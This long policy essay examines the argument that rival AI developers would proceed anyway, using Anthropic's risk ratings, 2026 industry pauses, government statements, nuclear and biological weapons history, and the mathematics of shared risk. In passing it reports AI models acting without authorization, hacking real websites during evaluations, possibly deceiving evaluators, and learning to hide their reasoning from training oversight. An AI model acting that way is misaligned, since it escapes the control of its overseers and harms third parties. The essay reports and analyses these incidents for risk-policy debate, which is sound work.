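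Low ratings and an estimated 25% chance of disaster can both be sincere, because the ratings cover existing models and the estimate covers the future. But this means a series of low ratings is not very reassuring. If thirty models together carried a 25% chance of catastrophe, with the risk spread evenly, each would carry just under 1%, and a company might honestly rate each one low. Nobody can check such ratings because, as thezvi notes, there seems to be no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium". More likely, the later models carry most of the danger, in which case the early ratings are of little use in deciding when to stop.

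The ratings also leave out the possibility that Anthropic is speeding up other developers, an omission the company calls a meaningful caveat to its conclusions about low risk. But it lists ways faster progress might make the world safer. Democracies might keep their lead over authoritarian governments. Developers might build advanced AI with something like today's training methods, which Anthropic thinks are less prone to produce dangerous goals than some alternatives. And powerful AI might arrive before computing hardware is plentiful enough to make progress faster still. These arguments are serious, but Anthropic still has only a low estimate of its direct contribution to the risk and no settled view on whether its indirect contribution is helpful or harmful.

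In February Anthropic concluded that continuing passed "a societal cost-benefit test". It relied mainly on its judgment that the risks were low, and briefly described the benefits of having Anthropic at the frontier, such as making safety practices cheap enough for others to copy and informing governments. It added that if the risks rose, its conclusion might depend more on those benefits.

Anthropic expected to rely more on the benefits as the risk rose, whereas a company that went ahead only because the risk was low would expect to slow down. Anthropic's approach can be rational, since larger benefits justify larger risks. But many of the benefits it lists depend on its staying at the frontier, so it can always cite them as a reason not to fall behind. The company says there are limits to what it would do to keep its position. In August, with higher ratings, it again concluded that continuing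 passed the test, and thezvi remarked that "they cannot be objective about this".

### What holding back achieved

As his concern grew, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. By September 2026 he believed AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within six to twelve months a misaligned swarm of agents, like the one in the OpenAI incident, could take over the entire internet. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behavior from them.

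By then, companies had begun to hold back in smaller ways. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra over concerns about its hacking abilities. Nolan reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorization. But on August 28, OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra.

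A month later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), reported that the model had not met the company's alignment standards. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In late November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment.

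By shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI removed one opportunity for things to go wrong, whatever its competitors did. If the model was unusually deceptive, the fault was specific to that model, and no rival was about to release the same one. The replacement argument, that such restraint achieves nothing, therefore fits this case poorly.

The argument is stronger when applied to Anthropic's delay, which was meant to gain time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Each week of waiting postpones them by half a day at most. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research during the delay, which does not bind anyone else.

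If six weeks of restraint by Anthropic delays the danger by only two or three days, then six weeks of its normal work presumably brings the danger closer by about the same amount. A company can't present its pause as an important sacrifice for the world and also describe the harm from its usual pace as negligible. Critics who dismiss the pause as a token gesture are likewise conceding that this part of Anthropic's work does little to hasten the danger.

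Two or three days may still be worth a lot if Amodei is right about the value of an extra year or two. If one extra year lowered the probability of extinction by five percentage points, and each day counted equally, two and a half days would lower it by about 0.03 percentage points, or 2.8 million fewer expected deaths. The five points are an illustrative assumption, and a few days at the wrong moment might be useless. But anyone who expects a large benefit from a year needs a reason to dismiss the value of a few days.

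The forecast also treats the delay mainly as a matter of timing, but a company that holds back may affect what others do, and there are signs that rivals could change course. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in September that he favored both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed Amodei's September call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

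People would behave like this in a collective action problem of the kind Anthropic describes. If they would all prefer that everyone slow down, the replacement argument supports seeking an agreement at least as strongly as it supports carrying on.

Leaders give up very little by endorsing a slowdown, however, and those who endorsed this one were asking for coordination that Amodei himself thinks will need government support. The two companies that paused over the summer were each reacting to incidents involving their own models, so the pauses don't show one company following another's good example. Anthropic's delay would be a better test, but it had only just begun in early December.

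### Whether Anthropic makes the race safer

Amodei thinks the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they understand what happens inside them, and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Well-built systems may also be among the best defenses against carelessly built or malicious ones. If he is right, it matters a great deal which developers build the most advanced models.

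Amodei's best recent example of good practice spreading is a commitment to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic made this commitment alone in September, and Amodei reports that a White House accord later recommended similar steps across the industry. This sequence is consistent with his view, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's commitment led to the recommendation.

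Critics dispute both that Anthropic is careful and that its influence outweighs the speed it adds to the race. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers, who included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The critics also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. The Next Web reported on the statement in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers counted more than a thousand signatures within a week.

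Amodei could accept that his company is not safe and still maintain that the world would be in more danger without it, so a low absolute standard of safety doesn't refute his net-benefit argument. The charge that Anthropic is racing is more damaging. Coxon, who had worked at both companies, said that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would be as responsible. If extra time before critical capabilities is as valuable as Amodei says, every month by which Anthropic has brought them forward counts heavily against it. Anthropic lists ways it may have done this but calls them hard to quantify, and thezvi would add that competitors, OpenAI in particular, push harder when they are behind.

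Anthropic's disclosures in August are mixed evidence about how careful it is. During one evaluation, its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only during a large review prompted by events at OpenAI. It had also repeatedly exposed models' private reasoning to the process that rewards them in training, which may teach a model to hide what it is thinking. thezvi thinks the mistakes make OpenAI's failures look less extraordinary, but he credits Anthropic with revealing a lot that it could have kept to itself. Publishing failures gives others a chance to learn from them, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has fewer failures than its rivals, as the net-benefit argument assumes.

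### Drift or learning

Decision-makers may also discount added risk without being greedy or misjudging the total. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are prone to gradually accepting more risk, as other organisations did before several famous accidents. In the years before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers saw that the seals in its booster rockets were eroding. Each flight that returned safely seemed to confirm that the erosion was acceptable. Eventually those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe, whereas previously those who wanted to go ahead had to prove that it was safe. People in such an organisation compare each new risk with the last one they accepted, so it never looks like much of an increase.

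Barkett and colleagues identify four causes: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, an organisational structure that keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, and the weakening of independent oversight. They find all four in AI development, but admit that "consistency is not proof", because a company that is learning also revises its rules. To tell learning from drift, they suggest checking whether the revisions follow new safety information, as they should if the company is learning, or competitors' moves. Drift should also make the rules more permissive over time.

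The written policies fit the drift account fairly well. Anthropic widened its exception and then gave up its promise to pause, partly because of competition and politics and partly because models are difficult to test. The 0.613 score is a small example of the same drift. The model passed the mark Anthropic had chosen, and the company found other grounds for the rating. Anthropic is also somewhat reassured because earlier models have not attempted anything catastrophic, although it treats this as only partial evidence.

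The companies' conduct in the second half of 2026 fits the comparison with NASA less well. NASA came to treat warning signs as normal, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic responded to theirs by taking steps to pause training. Anthropic also raised its risk ratings, and OpenAI withheld a finished model because of its test results. The companies made these decisions in response to safety information, as the learning account predicts. Changes in oversight were mixed. Anthropic invited evaluators into the company, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an external review of the August report.

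Normalization of deviance also has limits as an explanation. The people who approved the Challenger launch sincerely believed it was safe, whereas Amodei and Hubinger say openly that AI may end in catastrophe. Normalization of deviance could explain how their company came to tolerate a missed threshold, but not why people keep building a technology that they themselves think has a one in ten chance of killing everyone.

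## How governments have argued that rivals would go ahead anyway

American officials tend to answer calls for a slowdown by pointing to China. On September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei asked the industry to slow down, a reporter asked President Trump about the idea. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." According to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he also suggested that winning would help with the risks, and complained that "negative forces" were bringing up "things that won't happen".

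The claim that an American victory would help to contain AI's dangers is a net-benefit argument made on behalf of a country. It is needed only if those dangers might materialise, since otherwise going ahead requires no excuse. It also implicitly relies on the replacement argument that rivals would go ahead anyway, because slowing down can cost the United States its lead only if China keeps going. But Trump's main concern was which country would win. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, reasoned similarly when he accepted the need for "some guardrails" but said that losing the country's edge would be a national security threat.

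### American and Chinese statements since 2025

Vice President J. D. Vance had made the replacement argument more plainly the year before, but with less confidence. In February 2025 he told the AI Action Summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". That May the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause AI if it became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

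The White House was more certain in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which described "a race to achieve global dominance". The plan also acknowledged that the most powerful models might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. It reasoned that, because America led, the dangers found in American models would probably soon appear in its adversaries' models too. This is a sensible reason to test American models carefully, but it fits poorly with the replacement argument because it implies that American companies create each danger first and others follow.

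David Sacks, who was the White House's "AI czar" until March 2026 and still advises Trump, said that the United States was six to nine months ahead and that overregulation could hand China the lead (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). In September, however, he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier, and that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". If they were the frontier, no rival was about to build the same thing at the same time. Sacks objected to the antitrust exemption and government approval process that the companies wanted in return, because he thought product liability and market pressure already disciplined them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

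Sacks also doubts the alarm about AI. He suggested that Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). When Amodei proposed legislation on November 30, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and startups can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). An official who thinks the danger is largely a sales pitch has little reason to estimate how much American companies add to it.

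None of these statements gives a probability of catastrophe, either for the world as a whole or for the American share of the risk. Without one, a listener can't tell how much extra risk the officials would accept to stay ahead, or whether any amount would change their minds. The officials also don't use the small-share argument, which governments more often make about greenhouse gas emissions.

Sacks's estimate of the lead allows a rough check on the claim that slowing down would lose it. Amodei's proposal included a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. Ninety days is about half of a six-month lead and a third of a nine-month lead, so a single wait would leave the United States ahead even if China didn't wait and American companies got nothing done in the meantime. Several waits in a row could use up the lead, although companies would presumably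 continue other research during each one. Whether the lead would be lost depends on the length and number of the delays, and officials who speak only of winning or losing don't mention either.

Chinese leaders describe the competition differently in public. At the White House on September 24, Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries compete in AI but have more reasons to cooperate, and that both should keep the technology under human control. *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (Guangming Online, 2026) also reports that he wanted the two countries to stop "guarding against each other". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Xi's remarks with Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is".

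In a 2017 national plan, China's State Council described AI as a new focus of international competition and set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In a safety framework of September 2024, a Chinese standards committee listed the danger that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans, but gave no probability. Neither body argued that China could accept this danger because Americans would create it anyway.

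China may need that argument less, because a country that is behind gains time if the leader slows down. Xi's remark about guarding may have been aimed at American restrictions on the sale of advanced chips. In *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (Interesting Times with Ross Douthat, 2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution doubts that the two countries are in a race, because their goals for AI differ so much. Talk of cooperation commits China to little, and Xi has not offered to slow Chinese development if the Americans slow theirs.

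The two governments have agreed on smaller things. At the September summit they set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents, though Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has made clear which incidents would qualify. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected them to exchange good practices for testing models before release, according to ChinaTechNews (2026), in *US-China AI cooperation and competition*. After another summit in Shenzhen, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The two countries can evidently cooperate while they compete, but none of these agreements limits how powerful a model either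 side may build, so they aren't evidence of whether China would match an American slowdown.

Nobody can look up the answer. For some older decisions about weapons, historians can, because the rival's records and scientists have since become accessible.

### The atomic bomb and the fear of igniting the air

Fear of a German bomb drove the early American work on nuclear weapons. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Germany also had excellent physicists, including Werner Heisenberg, and it soon controlled uranium mines in Czechoslovakia and a heavy-water plant in Norway. Many scientists who joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, thought the Germans might be ahead.

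Germany was not close to building a bomb. By the summer of 1942 its leaders had decided against an industrial effort on the American scale, and its scientists continued with a small reactor project that never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Allies did not learn this until November 1944, when an intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg and found the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from them that there was no German bomb to fear.

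The German threat had been a real motive for starting the American project, but the work continued after that threat had gone. Goudsmit later wrote that when he told an officer how wonderful it was that the United States wouldn't need to use its bomb, the officer replied that if they had such a weapon, they would use it. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because the German threat had been his reason for being there. In a 1985 essay, he recalled that his colleagues' most common reason for staying was scientific curiosity, and that some feared for their careers. Military leaders had another reason to continue, the war with Japan.

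The same project had to consider a small chance of destroying the world. At a meeting of physicists in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a fission bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released might then heat the surrounding air enough to continue the reaction until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe soon found this extremely unlikely, and further calculations supported him.

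Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in Los Alamos report LA-602, dated August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They compared the rate at which fusion would add energy to a mass of hot air with the rate at which the air would lose energy as radiation. Burning could spread only if the gains exceeded the losses, but even with assumptions chosen to favour ignition, the losses were greater at every temperature. At the narrowest margin, the losses were about 1.6 times the gains, at a temperature that no bomb then under consideration could produce in a large enough volume of air. They thought another physical effect would widen the margin. Still, they called for more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

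Arthur Compton, who supervised the physicists in 1942, later gave two different accounts of how much risk he would have accepted. In his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, he recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. He and Robert Oppenheimer agreed that unless the calculations firmly ruled out an explosion of the air or the sea, nobody must ever make the bomb. Three years later the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him for a magazine and reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had exceeded about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower.

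The second account is doubtful. Buck was paraphrasing a conversation about events seventeen years earlier, and nothing in LA-602 yields a probability. Bethe rejected the story in 1976, writing that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but impossible. He was right about the physics. But a decision-maker in 1942 also had to consider the chance that the physicists had made a mistake, and nobody could use the calculation itself to show that this chance was below three in a million. In 1954 American weapons scientists expected a yield of about 6 megatons from the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test and got 15, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave.

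Still, people have often cited the three-in-a-million limit, and a stated threshold allows comparison with other risks. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk at that limit meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Hubinger's figure for AI is over 30,000 times the limit. Whichever account is accurate, Compton didn't argue that the Germans would take the risk anyway, though he could have. If they had been about to test a bomb of their own, an American test would have added almost nothing to the risk of ignition, since the same physics applied to both and the first explosion would have shown whether ignition would happen. But no German test was coming, so the Americans alone were creating whatever risk there was.

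The Manhattan Project therefore added to the danger beyond what Germany's program would have created alone. It gave the world nuclear weapons years before Germany could have, and the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed somewhere between 110,000 and 210,000 people. It also helped the next rival, the Soviet Union, whose first bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed an American design that the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed on. Still, the decision of 1942 wasn't foolish. Even a modest chance of Hitler alone having the bomb was a strong reason to insure against it, and the Alsos mission, which investigated the German program, didn't yet exist.

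### The hydrogen bomb decision

The Soviet test led some American scientists and officials to call for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which might be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission asked for advice from its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer. The members thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but they unanimously advised against making it.

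Six of them responded directly to the argument that the Soviets might succeed in building the hydrogen bomb. They wrote that an American programme "will not prove a deterrent to them", and that if the Soviets attacked with hydrogen bombs, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be a comparably effective reply. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi separately proposed that the United States invite other nations to pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought existing methods could probably detect a test, and so expose a country that broke its pledge.

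Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb on January 31, 1950, at a meeting that lasted about seven minutes. According to R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official who worked on nuclear policy, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it. His advisers said yes, and he answered that in that case there was no choice. His question was about Soviet ability, but the replacement argument also requires that the Soviets would build the weapon if the Americans refrained, and about as soon. The argument also doesn't address the committee's point that the United States could deter a Soviet hydrogen bomb without having one.

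Later evidence has largely supported Truman's belief about the Soviets. Andrei Sakharov, who became the leading designer of their hydrogen bomb and later a dissident, had joined the work in 1948, well before Truman's decision. He wrote in his memoirs that "nothing could have dissuaded" Stalin and his circle from going forward, and that they would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and exploited it. Sakharov knew the programme from the inside and had no reason to flatter either government, but he had no access to Stalin's deliberations and was describing what Stalin would have thought.

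American conduct still affected the Soviet programme. German Goncharov, a Soviet weapons physicist who studied the archives, found that Fuchs's reports on early American research had spurred the work that Sakharov joined. In February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, the Soviet government ordered its scientists to build a hydrogen bomb. The timing suggests that the order was a response to Truman's announcement, although the scientists already had a promising design.

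It is harder to judge how the American decision to build a hydrogen bomb affected the danger than whether the Soviets would have built one anyway. The United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, with a yield of about 10 megatons, roughly 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviets tested a smaller and less advanced type in 1953 and a bomb comparable in design to the American one in 1955. Herbert York, who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that American restraint would probably have delayed the Soviet weapon. He thought that even in a bad case, the United States could have caught up soon after a Soviet test. In the meantime it had a substitute, a pure fission bomb of 500 kilotons that it exploded in the same month as its hydrogen device.

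Truman's decision probably brought the larger weapons forward by some years but didn't create a danger the world would otherwise have escaped. Historians can't tell from the archives whether it also prevented Soviet blackmail or aggression. Sakharov's testimony is strong evidence against relying on unilateral restraint. It is weaker evidence against the agreement Fermi and Rabi proposed, because American leaders never offered it to Stalin.

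### Giving up biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States and confined its research to defence, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His officials thought the weapons were unpredictable and of little military use to a country with nuclear arms. Advisers such as the biologist Matthew Meselson also warned that by perfecting them, the United States would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a huge scale. The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years, and in 1972 the two superpowers signed a treaty banning such weapons.

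Soviet leaders cheated by approving a large secret expansion of their biological weapons programme in the early 1970s, much of it run through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme, preparing anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The West learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

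Anyone who predicted in 1969 that the Soviets would go ahead with biological weapons even if the United States stopped would have been largely right, but this doesn't show that Nixon's renunciation made the world more dangerous. Soviet biologists had their own reasons to promote the programme, including the money it brought to molecular biology, and it might have grown as much or more with an American programme to compete against. Some Soviet officials also assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that American intelligence encouraged this belief by using double agents to give Moscow false reports of a secret programme. If he is right, those reports made the renunciation less likely to influence the Soviets.

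If the United States had continued its biological weapons programme, the world would have had two large programmes instead of one, with twice as many places where an accident or theft could happen. Nixon's decision to end the programme also made the Biological Weapons Convention possible. The treaty had no inspections, though, and it may have left Western governments too trusting. On balance the decision was still a good one, because nuclear weapons already deterred a Soviet biological attack, so the United States lost little by it.

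Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins implies that AI has no such substitute. If second place really means defeat, a government has a reason to continue that Nixon did not have. But proof that a rival will carry on is not enough to justify joining in if a country can defend itself adequately from second place.

### Selection and hindsight

The belief that the rival would go ahead was wrong for the German bomb and largely right for the other two weapons. Three cases can't establish how often governments are right about this, because these decisions are famous and unusually well documented, and adding others would change the count. In 1960, for instance, John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour. By September 1961 American intelligence, helped by satellite photographs, estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 intercontinental missile launchers, and the United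 States was ahead.

The well-known cases probably overstate how often rivals go ahead, because two governments that each considered a weapon and quietly dropped it may have left little for historians to study. All these examples also involve secretive states at war or in a cold war, whereas frontier AI developers are mostly companies that sell their products to the public and learn of one another's advances within months.

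Hindsight also distorts the picture because Roosevelt's advisers didn't know what Goudsmit would find in Strasbourg, and Truman's had not read Sakharov. It would be unfair to judge them by facts they couldn't have had, but we can ask how hard they tried to learn about their rivals. The Americans organised Alsos only in late 1943, more than a year after the Manhattan Project began, although Alsos cost a tiny fraction as much. Truman's advisers never used Fermi and Rabi's proposal to test Soviet intentions.

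The risks people took can also look smaller in retrospect than they were. If LA-602's reasoning had been wrong, no historian would have survived to record the mistake. The fact that the air didn't burn in 1945 is good evidence about how nitrogen behaves, but much weaker evidence that the people who approved the test were careful enough.

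## How to calculate one contributor's share of a shared risk

A developer's marginal risk depends on how the danger it poses combines with the dangers its rivals pose, even if it can predict exactly what they will do and nothing it does would change that. A developer with a 10% chance of causing a disaster might add eight percentage points to the total risk, add nothing, or reduce it.

### Independent sources

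Suppose several developers could each cause a catastrophe through a separate failure, and one failure makes the others neither more nor less likely. The world escapes only if every developer avoids disaster. Multiplying their chances of avoiding it gives the chance of escape, and the remainder is the total risk:

total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the first developer's probability of causing the catastrophe, p₂ is the second's, and so on for all n developers. With three developers at 10% each, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the total risk is 27.1%. With only two, the total risk is 19%, so the third adds 8.1 percentage points. Multiplying the third developer's own probability by the chance that neither of the others causes the catastrophe (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9) gives the same figure more quickly. The third developer's failure is pivotal,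 meaning that it changes the outcome, only if neither of the others fails.

Each of the three developers adds 8.1 percentage points of risk. Together these additions make 24.3 points, 2.8 less than the total risk. The remaining 2.8 points are the probability that two or three developers fail, in which case no single developer's withdrawal would have prevented the catastrophe.

If the other two developers each have a 50% chance of causing the catastrophe, the third, with its 10% chance, adds only 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5 points, and the total rises from 75% to 77.5%. The third developer is as dangerous as before but looks much safer, because its rivals will probably cause the catastrophe anyway. Percentage points are a fairer measure than relative increases, but they too understate the danger from a company with reckless rivals once the total risk is high.

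AI developers' risks are unlikely to be fully independent, because developers train their models in similar ways and may share the same mistakes. Suppose each of the three developers still has a 10% chance of disaster, but that figure includes a 5% chance of a common flaw that would make all their systems fail. The total risk is then about 19%, and one developer adds about 4.5 percentage points. If the common flaw accounts for the whole 10%, the total is 10% and each developer adds nothing as long as the others continue.

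### Substitutes and complements

Sources of risk can also be perfect substitutes, meaning that any one of them is enough to add the full risk. Suppose the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack is 1% if neither of two companies releases a certain kind of model, and 3% if either or both do. Once both have released, the chance stays at 3% if one model is withdrawn and falls to 1% only if both are. Each company can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, even though together they have tripled the chance of an attack.

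Williams and colleagues set three conditions for misuse, which are that attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. Two equally capable models that meet these conditions are perfect substitutes. But an attacker who doesn't know which model is riskiest may use the best-known one. Switching can also be difficult, particularly from a model that runs on a company's servers to one that attackers have to run themselves.

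If even a minority of attackers wouldn't use a rival's unprotected model, a second company adds to the risk by removing its own safeguards. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, and 80 of them know about the rival's model and can use it. The other 20 would only ever use the second company's model. If that company removes its safeguards, the number of attackers who get help rises from 80 to 100, an increase of 25%.

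Accidents differ because the harm grows with the number of users. Williams and colleagues give the examples of models that offer bad medical advice or help with suicide attempts. If one conversation in a million ends in serious harm, a company that adds 50 million conversations can expect to add 50 victims, however many people its rivals have already harmed. Loss of control could be worse than if each system posed a separate risk, because several escaped systems might exchange code and strategies, making them harder to contain than any one alone.

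Systems that are more dangerous together than apart are complements. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that people can do harm with a combination of models even when each model is safe by itself. Suppose two models add nothing to a risk separately but four percentage points together. Withdrawing either one removes all four points, so the two marginal contributions sum to eight, twice the risk the models create together. A company that tests only its own model would find no added risk.

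Marginal contributions therefore don't generally add up to the total. In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to calculate shares that add up. Each contributor's share is the average of what it would add over every possible order of arrival. Two perfect substitutes each get half of the joint risk, as do two complements. The developer with two rivals at 50% would add 10 points if it came first, 5 if it came second and 2.5 if it came last, so its share is about 5.8 points. These shares are useful for dividing blame or costs, but a developer that wants to know what its withdrawal would achieve still needs the marginal figure.

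### When the winner decides the outcome

In the net-benefit argument, one developer gets far enough ahead that the safety of its system settles what happens to everyone. Joining such a race can lower the total risk. Let r be the newcomer's risk of causing a catastrophe if it wins, s its chance of winning, and r̄ the average risk of its rivals, weighted by their chances of winning before it joined. If the newcomer takes its chance of winning from the rivals in proportion to theirs, then:

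change in total risk = s × (r − r̄)

If the newcomer has a one-in-three chance of winning and a risk of 10%, and its rivals have a risk of 20%, its entry changes the total risk by ⅓ × (10 − 20), or −3.3 percentage points, from 20% to 16.7%. The total falls even though a company with a 10% risk is dangerous by any ordinary standard. But if its arrival also speeds up the race, leaving everyone less time for safety work and adding five points to each competitor's risk, including its own, the total is 21.7%, which is higher than if the company had stayed out. With these numbers, the newcomer does harm overall if the acceleration adds more than 3.3 points to each competitor's risk.

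The result also depends on which rival loses its chance of winning to the newcomer. Suppose the 20% average comes from two equally likely winners, a careful rival at 12% and a careless one at 28%. If the newcomer attracts staff and investors who would otherwise have gone to the careful rival, and its one-third chance of winning comes entirely from that company, the total risk falls by only ⅓ × (12 − 10), or about 0.7 percentage points. An acceleration that added one percentage point of risk would more than cancel this reduction.

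The argument depends most of all on the winner being able to stop the others from causing a disaster later. If it can't, each developer is a separate source of risk. Two rivals at 20% each create a combined risk of 36%, and a newcomer at 10% raises it to 42.4%. The same newcomer therefore reduces the risk by 3.3 points if the winner can stop the others, but increases it by 6.4 points if it can't. A company that relies on this argument has to explain how it would use a lead to protect the world from other developers' systems, as well as why its own are safer.

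### Repeated risks

The formula for independent sources also applies when one developer takes the same risk repeatedly. If ten firms each run a 1% chance of catastrophe every month, the total risk is 9.6% in the first month (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 70% over a year (1 − 0.99¹²⁰). One firm alone would have an 11% chance of causing the catastrophe within the year. Its marginal contribution is less than four percentage points, because the other nine would bring the risk to 66% without it.

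A firm can make its figures look smaller still by dividing its work into smaller steps. If it assesses the risk daily instead of monthly, each decision adds about 0.03% and seems trivial, but the yearly total is the same. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a limit might forbid an AI system from raising the likelihood of a given harm by more than a set number of percentage points. Repeated increases under such a limit wouldn't compound as they would under a relative one, but the total over some period would still need a cap.

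### Laboratories that alter dangerous viruses

Biologists had this argument around 2012, when laboratories in the Netherlands and the United States altered bird flu viruses so that they spread through the air between ferrets. The researchers wanted to learn what might allow such a virus to cause a human pandemic, and critics feared that an altered virus would escape and cause one. In 2014 the US government paused new funding for this kind of work while it reviewed the risks.

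Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The consequences of a lab escape of a potential pandemic pathogen*, used American records of four undetected or unreported infections of laboratory workers over 2,044 laboratory-years. They treated each infection as an escape because the infected person had gone home. This gave one laboratory about a 0.2% chance of an escape each year, and ten laboratories an 18% chance of at least one escape over ten years. As a worst case, they used 2.4% a year, derived from an official assessment of a planned laboratory in Kansas, and the ten-laboratory figure rose to 91%. Assuming a 30% chance that an escape would start a pandemic, they concluded that the risk of a pandemic could be as high as 27%.

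The last step understates the risk in their worst case. Multiplying 91% by 30% is correct only if there can be at most one escape, but at 2.4% a year per laboratory, they should have expected two or three over the decade, each with a 30% chance of starting a pandemic. Each laboratory's yearly risk of causing a pandemic is then 0.72%, and the total over 100 laboratory-years is about 51%.

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk of a pandemic directly. They multiplied the same 0.2% by a 5% to 60% chance of global spread and got between 0.01% and 0.1% per laboratory per year. Under their mildest assumptions, a pandemic would infect 24% of the world's seven billion people and kill 1% of those infected, or about 17 million people. Even at the lowest probability,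 that is about 1,700 expected deaths per laboratory per year. They acknowledged that the true risk might be lower because of extra safety measures, or because a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people.

Ron Fouchier, who led the ferret experiments in Rotterdam, thought these estimates ignored the precautions in laboratories like his. Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, noted that none of the recorded infections involved a virus, which gave him a rate below one infection in 70,000 person-years. He divided this by ten to account for airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs, and reduced it again for vaccination and antiviral drugs, which left less than one infection in a million years for a laboratory with ten workers. He then reduced the chance of onward spread by a factor of 100 because vaccinated and treated workers would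 shed less virus, by another factor of 100 for quarantine, and by a factor of two because the viruses were adapted to ferrets. He concluded that an infection would spread further less than once in 33 billion years.

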